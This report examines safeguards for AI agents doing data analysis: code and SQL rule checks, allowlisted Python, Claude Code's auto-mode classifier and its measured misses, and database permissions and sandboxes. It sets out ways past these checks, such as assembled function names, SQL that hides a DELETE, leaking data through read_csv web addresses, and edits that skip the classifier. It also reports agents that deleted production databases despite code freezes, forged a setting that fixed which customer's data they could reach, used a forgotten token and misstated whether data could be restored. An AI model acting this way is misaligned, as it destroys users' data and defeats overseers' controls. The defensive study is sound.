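The tree shows the code's structure, but some details exist only once the program is running. If the last line were `admissions.to_csv(path)`, the rule would see a write but might not know which file it affects. Python can also look up a function by a name that the program assembles from pieces:

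```python
save = getattr(admissions, "to_" + "csv")
save("admissions.csv")
```

No call named `to_csv` appears in this tree. A strict rule set would also have to forbid `getattr`, even though legitimate programs use it.

### Reading the SQL statement

SQL, the language of most databases, is much easier to check. Compare a query that counts admissions with a statement that removes some:

```sql
SELECT ward, COUNT(*) FROM admissions GROUP BY ward;
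DELETE FROM admissions WHERE systolic_bp IS NULL;
```

SQL has a limited set of statement types, and the type usually shows whether a statement reads or writes data. A parser can label a statement as a SELECT, which returns rows, or a DELETE, which removes them. SQL statements also name their tables, so a rule can allow changes to a scratch table while protecting the source. Python has no such labels, and uses a function call both to calculate an average and to erase a folder.

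The check still has to read the whole statement. This example for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, starts with WITH and ends with a SELECT, but it deletes rows:

```sql
WITH removed AS (
  DELETE FROM admissions WHERE systolic_bp IS NULL RETURNING *
)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM removed;
```

A rule that checks only the first word of a statement can miss a deletion later in the statement, whereas a parser finds it. Neither method can determine what a stored procedure will do from the statement that calls it, so a cautious rule set requires human approval for every procedure that nobody has reviewed.

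SQL rules work only on statements that reach the software checking them. If a Python script opens its own database connection and builds a query as it runs, a check on the agent's query tool never receives the statement. Database roles can cover this case because they apply to every connection. Separating reads from writes does not prevent a SELECT from disclosing data.

### Pausing at sensitive tool calls

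Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, and software can scan the program before it runs. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. An organisation lists the tools that need approval, such as those that change database records or call outside services. After the model writes its code, the software scans it for calls to those tools and, if it finds one, pauses until it gets approval. The organisation can also make approval automatic.

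In a demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and a rule that matches the wording of requests blocks this one before the agent receives it. An attacker is then assumed to get past that rule by rewording the request. The agent writes code to drop a database, and the approval rule pauses it. Checking the code is better than checking the request because people can ask for a deletion in endless ways, but the agent has far fewer tools that can perform one. However, a scan for listed tools would probably miss code that deletes the data through an ordinary Python library.

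Shlomov and colleagues tested CUGA's policies on 27 health-insurance tasks and 26 business tasks. The policies also included step-by-step instructions and warnings about unreliable tools. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. Tokens are the small units of text a model processes.

| | Success without policies | Success with policies | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance tasks | 75% | 100% | 53% |
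| Business tasks | 49.2% | 82.3% | 78% |

Two other models also improved, although one of them, GPT-4.1, used more than three times as many tokens on the business tasks.

These results measure whether the agent finished its tasks correctly, not how many harmful calls the approval rule would stop or how often it would interrupt harmless work. Shlomov and colleagues examined five policies separately on the business tasks, but none was an approval rule. The policies also addressed failures on the same 26 tasks, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

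One of the five policies did correct a silent error. A user asked how many candidates a job opening usually attracts, and the agent answered 2,913, which was the total for 40 similar openings. After the researchers added a policy to divide totals by the number of openings, the agent gave the right answer, about 73. A written rule can prevent a mistake in analysis if someone has already noticed that the agent makes it.

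### Running only part of the language

An organisation can list the permitted operations and refuse all others, instead of listing the dangerous ones. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Capital One that does this for Python. The system parses the code into a syntax tree and checks it against a configured subset of the language. It then executes the program statement by statement, enforcing limits on functions, imports, loops and running time.

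The researchers tested STELP on 164 short, safe programs and 470 unsafe versions of them. A language model made the unsafe versions by inserting problems such as endless loops, attempts to read protected files and commands that run text as code, and human reviewers removed the faulty examples. The researchers compared STELP with Meta's CodeShield, which searches code for known dangerous patterns.

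| | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 0% | 1.9% |
| CodeShield | 32% | 7% |

CodeShield missed about 150 of the 470 unsafe programs, while STELP missed none, which illustrates the advantage of listing what is allowed. STELP stopped 311 of the programs because they called a function that was not on its list, without having to recognise the attack. Another 30 ended in errors such as a missing key or a division by zero, which ordinary Python would probably have raised anyway.

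The test favoured STELP, though. Shinde and colleagues built its list from the minimum permissions that the 164 safe programs needed, then tested it on those same programs. The low false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how STELP would treat new code.

The tested configuration would also be useless for most data analysis. It permits eight standard Python modules, including `math` and `random`, but not pandas, the usual library for working with tables. It doesn't permit `open`, Python's basic function for reading a file, either. An organisation could add pandas to the list, but pandas can overwrite files, write to databases and fetch web addresses, so the administrator would have to approve its functions one by one. Nobody has shown that STELP would still get a perfect score after that change.

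STELP can also stop a program after it has had some effect. In one example, a program calls two permitted tools, one of which writes to a database, and then tries to open a network connection. Shinde and colleagues report that STELP blocks the program when it reaches the forbidden line. By then, the earlier calls have run. An analysis that stops halfway could leave a table partly updated.

When STELP rejects code, it explains the problem to the model, which can then rewrite the code. In the researchers' test, 90.2% of the samples needed fewer than two retries to repair, while 8% needed more than ten. But retrying can also get around a list of forbidden operations. An agent that cannot use `curl` to reach a website may try Python instead, without intending to evade the check.

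### Rules for the hospital analysis

In the hospital example, step 3 overwrites the source table with the reduced one, and step 4 sends patient postcodes to an outside web service. Suppose that the hospital combines the three levels of inspection in these rules:

- Database queries: allow statements that only read, and ask about all others.
- Shell commands: deny `curl`, a program that transfers data over the web, and allow `python3`.
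- Python code that the agent runs directly: ask about `to_csv` and `to_sql`, deny `requests.post`, and allow the rest.

The result depends on how the agent performs each step.

| Step | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Overwrite the table | A SQL statement that replaces it | Asks the analyst |
| 3. Overwrite the table | `to_sql` in code run directly | Asks the analyst |
| 3. Overwrite the table | `to_sql` inside `ward_mortality.py` | Runs |
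| 4. Send postcodes | `curl` | Blocks |
| 4. Send postcodes | `requests.post` in code run directly | Blocks |
| 4. Send postcodes | `read_csv` with a postcode in the web address | Runs |

The rules catch four of the six methods, but the share of operations they catch may be higher or lower, because agents use some methods more often than others. Writing a script and running it is an ordinary way to do an analysis, and the `python3` rule allows it. The hospital could remove that rule, but the analyst would then get an approval request for every script, often showing little more than a file name. A better fix is for the software to open the script and apply the Python rules to its contents. It would also have to check any files the script imports.

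The code in the last row leaks postcodes through a function for reading data. In pandas, `read_csv` can load a table from a web address, and that address can contain a postcode. The hospital could require approval for every `read_csv` call that uses a web address, but it would have to anticipate this risk, and dozens of other Python functions can also contact a website. Blocking network access from outside the code covers all of them at once.

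The rules also interrupt harmless work. Saving the finished table of death rates with `to_csv` triggers the same question as overwriting the source file. Comparing the file's path with a list of protected files would avoid some of these questions, if the path appears in the code.

### Speed, upkeep and intent

Rules add very little running time. On 262 short programs, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds, with a maximum of 520 milliseconds. Loops added more delay than simple statements, so code that goes through a large table row by row could slow down noticeably. Even the longest delay was much shorter than the time a person needs to read a request.

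Rules are also predictable. An administrator can apply a proposed rule set to a log of past actions and see exactly which ones it would have stopped. If an auditor asks why a script ran, the hospital can point to a particular line in the settings. A prompt injection cannot change what a rule blocks, although it can lead the agent to perform an operation that the rules allow.

The lists need regular maintenance, and mistakes are easy to make. Posit Workbench, Posit's server for data-science teams, lets administrators set different rules for different groups. In an example from Posit, one enforced file applies to everyone and another applies to contractors. The contractors' file completely replaces the general one, so any restriction the administrator forgets to copy into it no longer applies to contractors. Workbench logs the replacement, but someone has to read the log to notice it. Software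 updates can also stop rules from working. Posit Assistant no longer supports an older setting that controlled helper agents, so anyone who used it to deny them has to move the rule.

If the policy file for Snowflake's agent is damaged or unreadable, the agent denies actions by default. Snowflake also displays a banner so the user knows why work has stopped.

A fixed rule can't account for what the user wants, however well it is maintained. A forced `git push` can erase colleagues' work from a shared project, so *Help! My coding agent can run code* argues that an agent should never do it unasked. If the user explicitly requests it, it is probably reasonable. The command is the same in both cases, so a rule that checks only the command must treat them the same way. Deny rules therefore suit actions that no request could justify, such as deleting every file on the computer. An ask rule can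 handle the forced push, but only by adding another approval request.

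## Classifier models that decide which actions to stop

A classifier reads the user's messages as well as the action, so it can allow a forced `git push` that the user requested and block one that the user never mentioned. Its instructions are in ordinary language, and it has to determine whether code would, for example, send internal data to an outside service, rather than look for names like `curl` or `to_csv`. This makes it more flexible than a list of rules, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

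Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic described its design and reported its error rates in March 2026, and outside researchers have since tested it on harder tasks.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File reads, searches and anything the user's narrower allow rules permit | Runs |
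| 2 | Edits to files inside the project folder | Runs |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project | The classifier decides |

Suppose the hospital analyst uses auto mode to calculate the death rate by ward. The agent writes `ward_mortality.py` in the project folder, which is a tier 2 edit and is not checked. Running the script is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier's record of the session includes the earlier edit, and its instructions are to judge what the script does, not what the command looks like. It could therefore detect that the script overwrites the source table, which the file name doesn't reveal.

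The classifier would have less information if a colleague had written the script last month. The agent might read the file first, but the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent reads.

### What the classifier reads

The March design gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the commands and code it proposes to run. It removes everything else the agent wrote and everything the tools returned.

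Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because they might sway its decision. An agent about to delete a table could write that the user had implicitly agreed to it, which might lead the classifier to allow the deletion. Anthropic also withholds tool outputs, because they can contain prompt injections. If a web page tells the agent to upload a password file, the agent may do so, but the classifier's input shows only an upload that the user didn't request. A separate program scans tool outputs for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

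Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Withholding outputs leaves the classifier without some relevant facts. If the agent wants to delete a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injections.

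The classifier's lack of access to outputs is probably a bigger drawback in data analysis, because most of what an analyst needs to know is in the outputs. The classifier can read a line of code that drops admissions without a blood-pressure reading, but not the output showing that the line removed 6,000 of 48,000 rows. If a column of postcodes is named `loc_3`, the code alone doesn't show that the column is sensitive.

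An organisation can supply some of the missing facts in advance. Users can edit three parts of the classifier's instructions: a description of the trusted environment, a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, and a list of exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, so a hospital would need to name its own databases and internal services.

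The classifier compares an action with the block list, then with the exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. Its instructions define consent narrowly. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission, and "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. The block list covers destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review. None of these categories includes dropping incomplete rows from an analysis.

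### A fast filter and a slower review

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs unless the filter flags it, in which case the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding whether to block the action.

Anthropic measured the errors of the fast filter alone and of both stages together.

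| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

One error falls and the other rises because the slower review covers only actions that the filter has flagged. It can only uphold a block or release the action, and it releases some harmful actions along with the harmless ones.

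If 1,000 of an agent's actions reach the classifier and 10 of them are harmful, then at these rates the slower review prevents about 80 false alarms but lets through one more harmful action. That is worthwhile if the harmful action overwrites a scratch file, but the 80 false alarms may be preferable if it sends patients' postcodes to a stranger.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions to prevent such mistakes, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

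### What 52 cases can establish

A 17% false-negative rate on 52 overeager actions means the classifier missed nine of them. Even if the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 9% to 30%.

The fast filter's 6.6% works out to 3.4 of 52 actions, so it can't come from a single pass over the test set. It may be an average of several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. Either way, the rise from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of only five or six actions.

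The 52 actions come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they aren't a random sample and leave out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier reads. A system usually does somewhat better on cases used to design it than on new ones.

The false-positive rate is statistically much firmer, because 0.4% of 10,000 calls is about 40 blocks. But these calls also came from Anthropic's own staff, whose work is mostly unlike a hospital analyst's. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate for actions the classifier examined would be higher.

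### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends, so an overnight analysis could stop before it finishes.

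These limits make the slower review necessary. With the fast filter alone, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Without the review, long sessions would keep falling back to the approval requests that auto mode is supposed to replace.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. The share of sessions with a block doesn't measure how many blocks were correct.

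### Changes in August 2026

Anthropic published new results when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The results included the experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and a two-week test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

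Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would miss about 60 of those and 18 others, a rate of nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic used to make the changes, and it isn't comparable with the 17% for ordinary overeager actions. Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate on real traffic.

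The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more context. Its input now includes whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there, and whether a destructive command would discard work that version control hasn't saved. This partly reverses the March decision to give it so little context, although the added facts come from the software and not from the agent's own account.

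Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The category is meant to work like a deny rule, but the classifier still has to identify the actions that belong to it.

Outside researchers have reported successful attacks on auto mode, though their samples were small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes one such attack from August 2026.

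### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manual ones, which appears to favour auto mode. The gap was present at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

The comparison wasn't controlled, though, because users chose their own mode. A developer about to change a production database might switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the approvals worked well.

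The flagging is also a problem because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had in total or what made its systems flag a session. The following counts are invented to match the published percentages.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 120 |
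| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.12% |

In this example, a smaller share of flagged sessions involve harm in auto mode, but auto mode has nearly twice as many harmful sessions overall. This could happen if auto-mode sessions are longer and trigger more flags for minor reasons. If the systems flagged both modes at the same rate, auto mode would be safer. Readers can't tell from the published figures which is the case.

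The grading may also favour auto mode. A model scored how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, but Anthropic doesn't say whether clicking "approve" counted as asking. If it didn't, a risky command that a user understood and deliberately approved would count as harm under manual approval.

The comparison gives no sign that auto mode is worse than the approvals people actually give, but it doesn't show that switching a particular team to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

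### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting branches of code and restarting services. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many items they could refer to and how much was at stake.

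For example, one user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated system also contains other people's jobs with similar names. A fixed policy uses the ticket, owner and queue to determine which jobs the request covers, and cancelling any other job counts as harmful.

The researchers ran the agent in isolated containers and recorded 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with the policy, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

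| Actions | Harmful | Harmful and let through | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The classifier didn't check 93 of the actions (36.8%) because they were edits inside the project folder. The simulated systems kept their records in files such as `objects.json`. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the record instead. This had the same effect as a command that the classifier would have checked, although the agent wasn't trying to avoid the classifier.

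The same gap could easily matter in data analysis, where the project folder often holds the data. An agent that uses its editing tool to change a value in `admissions.csv` is editing a project file, just as if it had corrected a comment in a script. Version control is less of a safeguard for data, because many teams keep large or confidential data files out of it.

Even if the classifier had checked every edit, about 100 of the 142 harmful actions would still have run, assuming it caught harmful edits at the same rate as other harmful actions. At that rate, it would have stopped about 15 of the 51 harmful edits.

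Of the actions it did examine, the classifier blocked 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so a block on these tasks was hardly any evidence that an action was harmful. Some of the false positives came from the agent retrying blocked restarts one at a time. When the stakes were higher, the classifier blocked more actions of both kinds, which lowered the false-negative rate from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised the false-positive rate from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them outright.

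Two of the tasks closely resemble examples Anthropic had given of actions auto mode would block. In one example, an agent guesses which job "cancel my job" refers to, and in the other, an agent deletes remote branches after a vague request. In the stress test, 17 of 32 harmful job cancellations and 17 of 22 harmful branch deletions were not blocked.

The withheld outputs probably contributed to this. To identify a job as someone else's, the classifier would need the list of jobs and owners that the agent had read. Without it, a command that cancels one job looks routine. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation instead, since it tended to block commands affecting many items more often. They warn that this pattern partly reflects the mix of tasks.

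The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks in auto mode, compared with 38 with no permission checks. Most of the benefit came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised restarts in production.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they tested how auto mode handles difficult cases, not how often such cases arise. They ran each prompt once, with one model and simulated tools. The missing commands may also have led the agent to edit files more often than it would in a well-configured system. The researchers ran the tests in April 2026, before the August changes, some of which address the lack of context. But a request like "remove the old extracts" is normal in a data team, and it is ambiguous in the same way.

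### The same operation with different permission

A classifier that learned to block every deletion would look safe in many tests, but it would be useless to someone whose job involves deleting things. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to expose this problem. Each of its 50 written scenarios places one operation in four contexts, two in which the user has permission and two in which they don't, so a guardrail that always allows or always blocks gets half of the contexts wrong. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it.

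They tested eight guardrail configurations, not including Claude Code's classifier, on 160 of these cases. Two configurations made no mistakes, including Qwen3.5-27B, an open general-purpose model. Qwen3Guard, a model built to detect harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Detecting harmful content is evidently a different skill from checking whether an operation is permitted.

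A harder set contained 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, whose formal rules determine the right answer. The last row shows the result when both models had to approve.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard, OpenAI's model for applying written policies | 12 | 588 |
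| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding Safeguard to the larger Qwen model removed its only wrong approval, but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that Qwen alone would have allowed. If a hospital used this combination, its analysts would probably start looking for ways around the check. But a second reviewer can be worthwhile when the first is weak. Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and only eight correct ones.

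Jing and colleagues also found that a guardrail can appear safe because it is broken. They asked the smaller Qwen model to give its findings and evidence along with its decision, and in one run none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead. But the model had refused only 22 of them. It had answered the other 58 in a format the software couldn't read, and unreadable answers block the action by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations got through. When the researchers forced the model to use the right format, it still stopped every forbidden operation in that run and allowed 71 of the permitted ones. In repeated runs, the repaired version let through between zero and six forbidden operations. A false-negative rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate and a count of failed reviews.

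The best models scored almost perfectly on the benchmark, while auto mode did much worse in the stress test. The benchmark gave each model the policy and the evidence about who had permission, whereas auto mode's classifier had to infer much of this from the user's request. The tests differ in other ways too, so this can't fully explain the gap, but it suggests that giving a classifier better information could help more than adding another classifier. Each benchmark case is also a single decision, while in a real analysis a harmful result can build up over many steps.

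A classifier can be too permissive when the user has clearly requested an action. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access agents' defences leave open, auto mode allowed every call that the researchers requested in the user's own message. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes judging actions by their observed effects, describes a case in which the user asks for a deployment tool by name and auto mode lets it run. The tool also overwrites source code, an effect that neither the request nor the command reveals.

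### Classifiers in data tools

Some data analysis tools now use classifier approval too. Databricks' Genie Code gained its auto-approve mode on June 4, 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), which sells a version of Databricks on its cloud service. The mode was optional at first, for users who didn't want to approve each action. Databricks now describes classifier approval as the default, but its documentation doesn't include the date of the change.

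Genie Code's classifier has permission rules that are more relevant to data work than those of a classifier built around code repositories. Databricks says the classifier approves actions that are needed for the request and involve resources the user owns or has mentioned. These include read-only queries, edits to the user's notebooks and writes to the user's tables. It is supposed to block changes to permissions, transfers of data to third parties and operations more destructive than the request implies, such as adding CASCADE to a command that deletes a table, which also deletes objects that depend on the table.

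In the hospital example, the classifier should block sending postcodes to an outside service. It is less clear whether it would block overwriting the source table. If the analyst owns the table, the overwrite resembles the writes that Genie Code normally approves, but a request for death rates doesn't require changing it. To block the overwrite, the classifier would have to detect that it was unnecessary. The classifier would probably allow reading the table and printing the two-patient cell as part of the request.

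Other vendors have taken a similar approach. Snowflake offers its Auto mode as a preview, and Amazon has added a reviewer called "Approve for me" to Kiro.

There appear to be no published error rates for these classifiers on data analysis. Databricks says it tested its AI features extensively with simulated users, including thousands of interactions that tested protections against harmful content and insecure code. It doesn't report how often Genie Code's classifier approves a harmful action or blocks a harmless one. Anthropic's figures come from software development, where reading files is much less sensitive than in data analysis, so they don't show how often a classifier would make mistakes on data analysis.

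A useful test could borrow the design of Jing and colleagues and pair one statement, such as one that replaces the admissions table, with two different requests. A good classifier would allow the statement if the user had asked to clean that table and block it if the user had asked only to count deaths. The test would also need ambiguous requests like those Ji and colleagues used, and tables whose column names don't reveal what they contain.

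Vendors have not yet published such results, and their own advice is fairly cautious. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists manual approval as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, but new versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. A hospital that follows this advice has to change the default itself. Databricks allows customers to use its AI features with regulated health data under certain conditions, but advises them to keep auto-approve off in sensitive workspaces.

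## Limiting what code can reach and testing its effects first

People, rules and classifiers all let some harmful actions through. A limit on what the code can reach applies even to approved actions. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete rows, a deletion fails even when the analyst has clicked "allow".

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

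The warnings did not change what the agent could do. At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so the agent's development connection could also delete live records. SaaStr adds that Replit's users had no way to enforce a code freeze. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, where other input to the model could outweigh it.

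It isn't clear why the agent deleted the data. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, while the Japanese technology site @IT reports that it judged recreating the tables to be the cleanest fix. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent also wrongly wrote that Lemkin couldn't roll back the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data.

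Replit responded by separating the development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. According to its current documentation, a published app gets its own production database, which Replit creates automatically in most cases. If the databases had been separated this way earlier, the agent could have destroyed only test data, even after ignoring the eleven warnings.

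Testing whether an agent obeys instructions can't provide the same assurance. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that passing trials limits the likely rate of failure but doesn't rule failure out. For example, if an agent respects a code freeze in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would break the freeze about 30 times.

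### Database permissions

Suppose the hospital creates an account called `agent_role` with no permissions at all, and then runs these statements in PostgreSQL:

```sql
CREATE VIEW admissions_for_agent AS
  SELECT ward, died, systolic_bp FROM admissions;
GRANT SELECT ON admissions_for_agent TO agent_role;
```

A view is a saved query that users can read like a table. The agent can now calculate the death rate by ward from three columns. If it tries to read postcodes or overwrite `admissions`, the database returns an error, whether the agent uses its query tool or a Python script that opens its own connection with this account. The view could also limit the rows, for example to one hospital site. Many databases can apply this limit directly to a table, which is called row-level security.

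A read-only account may still be able to change data by calling a stored procedure, because the procedure can run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's. The hospital therefore has to control which procedures the account may call.

AI-written code should be able to reach only what its task requires, even if the user has wider access. Baig and colleagues tested this on a service that keeps many customers' data in one database. In one version, the agent named the customer whose data it wanted, and the service checked that the agent's account had access to that customer. When the researchers gave the agents a plausible reason to look at a customer outside the task, the agents tried to do so in 26 of 41 trials. The service returned the data all 26 times because the account had access.

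The researchers then removed the customer's name from the tool so that the agent couldn't ask for a different customer. This worked unless the agent could edit the setting that recorded which customer it was working for. In 12 of 56 trials, the agents forged that setting. A hospital analyst with access to six studies should therefore give the agent an account that covers only one of them, and make sure the agent can't change which one.

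Row limits can also slow queries. Baig and colleagues found that one way of writing the limit made queries 57 times slower in a production database. Writing it differently restored the speed, but only where the table had a suitable index.

### Copies, sandboxes and credentials

When an analysis needs to change data, for example to clean it, the agent can work on a copy. In the hospital example, step 3 would reduce the copy to 42,000 rows and leave the source table with 48,000. The copy needs its own account, without write access to the original, because an agent that can write to both may confuse them. The copy also needs the same protection as the original, because it contains the same patients' data.

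A sandbox applies similar limits to files and networks. Without one, an agent normally has all of the user's file permissions. @IT describes a December 2025 case in which Claude Code, asked to tidy up the packages in an old repository, ran a command that erased the user's entire home directory. In a sandbox that exposed only the repository, the command could not have deleted anything else.

Cutting off the network would stop step 4, the transfer of postcodes, whichever Python function the script used. The hospital would then have to place the data inside the sandbox or permit a single connection to the database. The agent also couldn't install packages, so some products allow access to a list of approved sites. This is a weaker limit because requests to those sites can also carry data.

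*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise control for personal assistants. The system tracks each private item, such as a passport number, through the agent's program and checks whether the user has agreed to share it with a given recipient. It blocked every disclosure attack in the researchers' tests and lowered the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. However, it relies on assistants using services with well-defined interfaces, and the researchers note that the improvised scripts of coding agents are harder to analyse. Data analysis scripts pose the same difficulty because they can merge and transform thousands of private values before sending anything.

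An agent can bypass all of these limits if it finds a credential, such as a password or access token, that permits more than its own account does. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider, and it also erased the backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Landymore reports in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that the agent had run into a login problem and found a token with "blanket authority" that nobody at the company knew existed. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. The cloud provider later restored the data.

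Landymore cautions that the founder's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. If the account is right, a short-lived credential would probably have helped, because the forgotten token would have expired. But expiry doesn't prevent misuse of a current token, since nine seconds is shorter than any practical token lifetime. The token also needed narrower permissions, and the backups needed to be out of its reach.

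The table shows what each limit would do on its own in the hospital example.

| Limit | Step 3: overwrite the source table | Step 4: send postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Fails | No effect |
| No access to the postcode column | No effect | The agent has no postcodes to send |
| Working copy | Changes only the copy | No effect |
| Sandbox without network access | No effect | Fails |

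None of these limits affects step 2, where the agent drops 6,000 rows from its calculation, or step 5, where it prints a cell that counts two patients. Both steps use only data the agent is allowed to read.

### Showing the model only metadata

A sandbox without network access doesn't stop patient data from reaching the company that runs the model, because the surrounding software still sends the model the code's output. If the agent prints the first five rows of a table, the model receives five patients' records.

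Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, describe a design that closes this route. The model receives metadata describing the table and writes a program. Other software runs the program where the data is stored and shows the result to the user, but by default doesn't send it to the model.

Their example uses a public table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife. A user asks which five species caused the most expensive damage. The software sends the model about 4 kilobytes of metadata, roughly 1/300 the size of the table. The model writes a short program that adds up the costs by species. The program's output, which the model never receives, ranks Canada geese first, with $15.4 million over 190 collisions.

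For the hospital's table, the metadata might look like this (the postcodes and the range are invented):

```text
Rows: 48000
- died: categorical - [0, 1]
- systolic_bp: number - range 58 ... 241, 6000 null/empty
- postcode: string - 9120 distinct values (e.g. "ZZ1 4AB", "ZZ3 9QT", ...)
```

This is enough to write the analysis, and it even shows that 6,000 blood-pressure readings are missing. But it also contains real data. Pawlak and colleagues' software includes three examples from a column like `postcode`, and the highest value in a range is usually one person's reading. A hospital would have to remove such details, but the model may then write worse code because its input no longer shows what the values look like.

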